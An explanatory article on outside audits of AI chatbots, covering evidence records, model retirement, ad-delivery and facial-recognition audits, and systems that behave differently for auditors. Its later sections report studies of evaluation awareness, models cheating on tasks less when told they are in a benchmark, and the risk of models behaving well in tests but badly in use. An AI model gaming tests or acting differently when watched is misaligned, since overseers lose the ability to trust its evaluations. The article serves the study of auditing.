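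Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

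Embedded evaluators can study things that outside auditors cannot see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But the assessments announced at OpenAI concentrate on training, internal use and safeguards. None is designed to measure whether ChatGPT gives Spanish-speaking voters worse answers than English speakers, or whether its salary advice changed last month. An outside auditor can test both without OpenAI's approval and publish all her findings, though she may not be able to explain them.

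## What must be recorded and kept for the findings to count as evidence?

An outside auditor's records should let a stranger see what she asked the system, what it returned and under what conditions. If the company disputes the audit, it can consult its own logs, but she has only what she saved. She usually can't fill a gap later, because the system may have changed by then.

### A record of one answer

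The table gives a record for one answer in an invented audit of a chatbot's advice about medicines.

| Field | Example | What could differ unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?", first message in a new chat | The wording or the earlier turns |
| Raw output | The whole reply, with its links and warnings | Anything the score leaves out |
| Time | Sent 14:02:11, finished 14:02:19 UTC, 1 December 2026 | A brief fault or a news event |
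| System | The product's website, free plan, no version shown | The model, or the route to it |
| Settings | Web search on, reasoning level automatic | The tools or effort behind the answer |
| Account | New, stated age 30, memory off | Personalisation |
| Location | Network address in Ohio, browser in US English | Local rules and search results |
| Status | Completed at the first attempt | Refusals, errors and retries |
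| Screen capture | Image of the full page | What the user saw |
| Score | "Incomplete", scorer version 3, 2 December | The standard of marking |

For an API, the system entry should contain the exact endpoint name and any version given in the reply. If the product shows no version, the auditor should write that down, because a blank could also mean nobody looked. She needs both the screen capture and the text, because the text may lack a warning banner and the image doesn't show where the links lead.

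The status entry for a failed request has to record how it failed. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) repeatedly asked language models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, to see whether the list stayed the same. An earlier version reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the collection program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged any slower reply as a connection failure. Models that reason at length could easily exceed that limit. The provider had withdrawn the original models by then, so Sarkar could not establish the cause and retracted the claim.

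### One missing field

Suppose an auditor finds 20 wrong answers to 200 questions in March and 40 in September. She recorded that web search was on in September but not whether it was on in March. If search was on both times, the chatbot has probably become worse. If it was off in March, the extra errors may come from the search results. She can't find out which by asking more questions in September. If she saved the raw replies, the links in them may show that search was on in March, but if she kept only the scores, she can't say what changed.

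In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat a study in which GPT-4 had successfully translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. The original paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so they chose one from June 2023. They ran the test 15 times and got success rates of roughly 46% to 55%. The gap may come from a difference between model versions, or from the software for running the translated programs, which the new team had to assemble itself.

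Of the 69 studies the team examined that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to have published everything needed for a rerun. Only five actually had, and the team could not fully reproduce any of those five. Missing files obstructed the reruns of six of the 18 studies, and withdrawn models obstructed the reruns of five.

### Raw outputs and retired models

After a provider withdraws a model, auditors can still rescore its saved replies with a better scorer, but they can't ask it new questions. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and on 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight models in the main results. By 17 August, ten of the 15 models the study mentions were gone, including some that Sarkar had tried only as substitutes.

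Nobody can now repeat the study as Sarkar designed it. But Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and used them to check whether consistent answers were also correct, which the original scores did not measure. Nearly a fifth of the time, when a model marked an item as copied from the prompt, the prompt did not contain it. The larger of two Mistral models was slightly more consistent than the smaller one but less accurate. Sarkar's program began saving raw outputs only partway through, so one of the eight models had none to check.

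Model retirement also affects much of the medical literature. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of them, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. The count leaves out papers whose abstracts say only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because those names don't identify a version.

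An auditor who learns of a model's retirement date can run a last wave before it. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet so that its results would be comparable with those of the study it was repeating. If the replacement is already available, she should run the wave on both models in the same week, so that she knows how much of the next change in her results comes from the switch.

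Companies could also keep old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that retiring models restricts research and promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but it does not promise outsiders access. Even with the weights, an auditor would need saved outputs, like those that Cen's team and Vasilyev released, to show what the whole product had told its users.

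### Proving that nobody altered the record

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. If someone changes "unsafe" to "safe" in a saved reply, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its code.

A hash offers little protection if the auditor keeps it beside the file, since she could edit the reply and calculate a new hash. So she sends the hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and digitally signs both without seeing the reply. The signature proves that the file existed by that time, but it doesn't show when the chatbot wrote the reply.

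One timestamp can cover a whole wave if the auditor lists the hashes of all the answers in a single file and has the timestamping service stamp the hash of that list. If she later drops an inconvenient answer, anyone with the list can see that one is missing. She could still have dropped it before stamping, or stamped five waves and published the one she liked. Announcing the questions and the number of queries in advance makes both harder.

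The Internet Archive and many libraries save web pages in a standard file format called WARC. It stores a browser's requests and the responses, with their times, so that other people can reopen the page years later. The file may contain the auditor's login data, which she must remove before sharing the file. Removing the data changes the file's hash, so she should timestamp both versions and leave the original with someone who can compare them.

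Copies at separate institutions protect the record against loss as well as tampering. Angermeir and colleagues found that the materials for one study with a badge for permanent availability were no longer available because the online repository had expired.

All these measures prove what the auditor stored, but they don't prove that she captured it faithfully. Anyone can edit a web page in their own browser, take a screenshot, and then hash and timestamp the fake. An honest auditor's record can also be incomplete. A hash would have certified the answers that Cen's team cut short just as well as full ones. A second person who asks the same questions at the same time on separate equipment provides better evidence of faithful capture. The company's own logs also provide better evidence, if it still has them and agrees to check the auditor's record against them.

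### Keeping and deleting

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and organisations that use them to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed this requirement from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems. It would help an outside auditor only indirectly, because the Act gives access to the logs to regulators rather than to her. The logs also need not contain every answer, and an ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. If she audits a hiring tool once a year, the logs from her previous audit may already have been deleted, so even a regulator may be unable to check those results.

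Courts can order companies to keep more records than they normally would. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a US magistrate judge told OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased those within 30 days, and objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. That is far more than any outside auditor could collect, but the users had no say in whether their conversations were handed over.

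An auditor's records may also contain personal data, especially if she collects what other people published or donated. EU data-protection law generally forbids keeping such data longer than its purpose requires, but allows longer storage for research with suitable safeguards. If someone asks her to erase their data, she can refuse when erasing it would seriously impair the research. If she hashes each answer separately, she can erase one answer, leave its hash in the list, and still prove that the others are unchanged. However, hashing does not make a short item such as a phone number anonymous, because anyone can hash every possible number until one matches.

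Some outputs are dangerous or illegal to keep. If a chatbot writes usable instructions for a weapon, the auditor can store the text offline and publish only the score and the hash. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, often with no exemption for researchers, so she should report them and keep only what the law permits, such as the time and a written description. Other researchers will then find it harder to check her finding, as with Bouchaud's unpublished images.

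### Six years of Facebook audits

In 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers hide housing ads from African Americans. Facebook promised to catch illegal ads. A year later, ProPublica found that advertisers could still exclude African Americans, mothers of high-school students and people interested in wheelchair ramps. In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by civil-rights groups and created a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads, with fewer targeting options. ProPublica then tested the portal with researchers from Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn, and found that the audiences were still skewed.

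By then, researchers had begun buying pairs of advertisements with neutral targeting to separate the effect of Facebook's delivery software from that of the advertiser's instructions. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes one such test, in which more than 80% of the people who saw bodybuilding advertisements were men.

In June 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled the Justice Department's first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to drop one audience-selection tool and build a system to even out delivery. The new system compares the people who could see an advertisement with those who do:

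variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of eligible views − group's share of actual views|.

Eligible views are all the views of advertisements on Meta by people in the target audience in the previous 30 days. If men and women each account for 50% of eligible views, but men account for 40% and women for 60% of the views of one housing advertisement, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. Of the advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance by gender of no more than 10%, and 81% had to have a variance by estimated race of no more than 10%.

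Meta pays an outside reviewer to check compliance. But according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the reviewer recalculates the variance from figures that Meta supplies, without running any test advertisements. Like a hash, this recalculation can't show that the figures themselves are right, even if the arithmetic is correct.

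Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisements with and without the new system. The system reduced the variance, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. The target also counts views rather than people, so Meta could meet it by showing an advertisement to the same women several times. Running a separate campaign for each group reached more people in every group and cost less.

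Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the court extended it, anyone who wants to know whether the system still works may have to test it from outside.

### The follow-up to Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three companies' software identified the gender of people in 1,270 photographs. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was never above 0.8%. In August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two more companies.

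| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The pattern suggests that public criticism led the three companies to improve. But there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell how much those two improved over the same period without being named. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software. Both announcements came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one of the causes.

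### Why most audits change little

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultants and companies. Only some of these audits led to consequences such as a redesigned product, a fine or a new rule. The effects were clearest for journalists' audits and often hard to identify for academic ones.

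Birhane and colleagues attribute this more to what auditors choose to study and what they do with the results than to the quality of the measurements. Academic authors rarely demanded specific changes. About a third of their abstracts on particular products, models or algorithms mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability. Audits tended to achieve more when auditors publicly named a company and when journalists, activists or regulators took up the findings. By contrast, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned its own audit and set the scope. It did not announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces until a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

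Birhane and colleagues compare a broad sample of academic papers with the work of two prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, so the comparison between professions is uneven. An average newspaper's audit may achieve no more than an average academic's. Effects can also take years to appear, as they did at Facebook, so some of the academic audits may have had consequences after the review ended.

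## Can a company or a model behave differently for auditors?

A well-kept record proves which outputs the auditor received, but ordinary users may have received different ones. A provider may recognise auditors and treat them better than other customers, or it may improve only the behaviour that auditors measure. The model may also detect from its input that it is being tested and answer differently, even if nobody at the company intended this.

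### Volkswagen and later cases

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently during official emissions tests. American regulators tested new diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a standard driving pattern. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only then, which meant that repeating the test would not have exposed it. About 11 million cars had the software.

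Online services have done similar things. In 2017, the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had identified officials investigating its drivers and shown them a false version of its app.

A company can also improve what auditors measure without recognising any particular auditor. In April 2025, Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and that version ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. It can be hard to tell whether an improvement extends beyond the test. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test of facial-analysis software, they used the same photographs, so they could not tell from the results whether the companies had improved as much on other faces.

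An auditor can check for this by keeping some questions secret. Suppose she publishes 200 of her 400 questions, and a year later the error rate has fallen from 10% to 2% on the published half but only from 10% to 9% on the secret half. Most of the improvement applies only to the published questions. But the company receives every question she sends, so the secret half won't stay secret forever. She should replace some of it in each wave.

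### When clean results mean nothing

A system that recognises every query from an auditor can treat auditors and users differently. The auditor's results would be the same whether the company served its users equally well or much worse. More queries wouldn't help, because the auditor would still see only how the system treats auditors.

If the system recognises only some of her queries, she can still learn something. Suppose it recognises a share d of them and answers those perfectly, but fails on a share p of all other queries. Then

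observed failure rate = (1 − d) × p.

Suppose a system fails ordinary users 10% of the time, but recognises 90% of audit queries and doesn't fail on those. An auditor would then see a failure rate of 1%, or about ten failures in 1,000 queries. The failures are real, but the auditor underestimates the rate tenfold. Recognition also weakens the evidence from an audit that finds no failures. If the system recognised 90% of the queries, 3,000 answers without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in 100, instead of one in 1,000. An auditor rarely knows what share of the queries the system recognised.

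If audit queries look like ordinary users' queries, any rule that flags most audit queries will also flag many ordinary ones, and the company has to give those users the better treatment too. If the two are identical in everything the company can see, including the account, payment, network address, timing and wording, it can't treat them differently at all.

### A test that resembles normal traffic

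Many statistical tests for a changed model send the same prompt repeatedly, which few customers do. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

The auditor needs her own copy of the model that the provider claims to serve. She sends 100 prompts to the provider and gets one reply to each, then has her copy answer each prompt 100 times. She scores every reply by where each of its tokens ranks in her copy's list of likely next tokens. For each prompt, she then ranks the provider's score among her copy's 100 scores. If both models are the same, the provider's score is as likely to rank 10th as 90th, and over many prompts the ranks spread evenly. If the provider is using another model, the ranks tend to cluster.

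The researchers simulated providers that secretly sent a share of requests to a different model, and averaged the detection rate over shares from 0% to 100%. When the substitute was the same model stored at 4-bit precision, the new test's average detection rate was 39% to 64% for three models, compared with 21% to 63% for Model Equality Testing. Neither test was reliable when the substitute was the 8-bit version, which is closer to the original. The new test was best at detecting hidden instructions that removed a model's safeguards, at 86% to 90%.

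It also flagged two of four commercial endpoints in more than 95% of repeated trials. Model Equality Testing flagged the same two and one other, but the last was a false alarm caused by a missing space at the start of each reply.

These experiments don't show that the disguise works, because the simulated providers chose which requests to divert at random and none of them tried to spot the auditor. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried the test against a provider who knows the method. WildChat is also public, so unpublished questions from real users would be safer. Like API-TAIL, the test works only for models with published weights.

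### Many collectors and donated records

Realistic wording doesn't help if all the queries come from one account that the company knows belongs to an auditor. Spreading the queries among collectors with no visible connection to one another makes it harder to recognise all of them. If there are 20 collectors and the company has an 80% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, its chance of recognising all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Using the same script or sending the same questions at the same minute would undo much of this advantage. Comparing the collectors' results can also help, because a few accounts that get much worse answers than the rest may be the ones the company missed.

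Donated records provide a more direct check because a company can't treat future donors specially unless it can predict who they will be. Suppose donors' records contain 500 answers to questions about medicines, and 8% of them are wrong. The auditor sends the same questions from her own accounts at about the same time, has someone mark both sets without knowing which is which, and finds that 3% of her answers are wrong. The gap suggests that the system treats her differently, but not necessarily because she is an auditor. The donors may have had longer histories, cheaper plans or earlier messages that affected the answers. She can narrow down the cause by asking some donors to send the questions again in new chats with memory off.

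### Secret dates and minimum samples

A random schedule makes it harder for a company to prepare for an audit, provided that the company doesn't know the dates. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its own service twice a year for six years. An auditor checks some of the 12 reports against the true figure and objects if the gap is larger than the margin of error for the company's sample.

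| Audit schedule | Company always overstates by 5 points | Company overstates only when it expects no audit |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, at the sixth report | Caught at the sixth report | Never caught |
| Every third report | Caught at the third report | Never caught |
| Four random dates, disclosed | Caught at report 2.3 on average | Never caught |
| Four random dates, kept secret | Caught at report 2.3 on average | Has to guess, and caught at report 3.1 on average |

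The middle column mostly reflects when the first audit fell. A one-off audit of the first report would have caught the constant overstatement. The right-hand column matters more. Choosing audit dates at random didn't help when the company knew them, but when they were secret, the auditor in all 30 simulated runs caught the company that tried to guess them. With four secret dates among 12 reports, the company had a 1 in 495 chance of guessing all four.

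Even an auditor who checks every report can miss an overstatement if the company shrinks its sample. Cutting the sample from 1,000 to 100 widens the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 10, so a 5-point overstatement passes. A rule that flagged any audited sample below 500 caught this tactic at the first audit, though it would also flag an honest company with few cases to report.

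These results come from a simulation with invented data, and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers so that the cheating would work. The company that knows the audit dates was bound to escape detection. The results therefore support the reasoning behind secret audit dates and minimum sample sizes, but they don't show how often real companies cheat or how well these measures would work against them. The simulated auditor also checks a company's own reports and knows the true figure, whereas an outside auditor has to measure it by querying the system. The outside auditor chooses her own sample size, but rate limits or closed accounts can reduce it. Setting a minimum in advance keeps her from mistaking a sample too small to reveal a problem for a clean result.

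### Models that recognise tests

None of these precautions prevents the model from noticing that a question looks like a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it has become common in safety testing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

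The 96% counts cases in which the model raised the possibility that it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or acted on that. For the same model, Anthropic looked more narrowly for internal signals that linked awareness of a test to a particular choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

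Researchers also can't establish whether a model suspects a test by asking it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the question itself may make the model suspect one.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Several experiments found that a model's behavior often changes little when it knows it is being evaluated. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

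The researchers also compared the tests with similar situations in real use, which outsiders can't do. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what happened at Volkswagen. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. The tests may also have been harder in ways the researchers did not control for, so the experiment with the stated purpose is better evidence than this comparison.

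Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals of test awareness in an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the company's report, this had limited effects on deception and power-seeking but made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse. If the summary is right, ordinary tests may have made the model look somewhat more resistant to misuse than it was.

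A newer result, from peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), gives more reason for concern. peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.1's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. This was a few days' work on one deliberately obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also fit with OpenAI's finding, since the line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

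The worst possibility is a model that behaves well in tests and badly once people are using it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could do this, and that evaluators need access to its internals to find out whether it does. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

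### Are audits of ordinary use safer?

Many outside audits give the model far fewer signs that it is being tested. A question about the deadline for registering to vote in Ohio reads the same whether it comes from an auditor or a voter. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did little better than chance at telling realistic test transcripts from records of real use, even though those tests concerned sabotage at an AI company. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

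Other audits are easier to recognise. Few users ask a chatbot to repeat a Wikipedia article word for word or to rate 40 presidential actions in one message. Tests of rare, dangerous behaviour are also likely to seem staged, because they need an unusual situation. A realistic question protects the auditor only against recognition by the model, because the company can still see her account and payment details.

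An auditor can measure part of the problem by sending each question twice in separate chats, once as a user would write it and once with a sentence saying that it is part of a test of chatbot accuracy. If the answers differ in quality, the model is sensitive to being told about a test. If they don't, either the model isn't sensitive to being told, or it treated both versions as tests. Comparing the answers to her plain questions with the answers to the same questions in donated records can help separate these explanations, because the donors were not testing anything.
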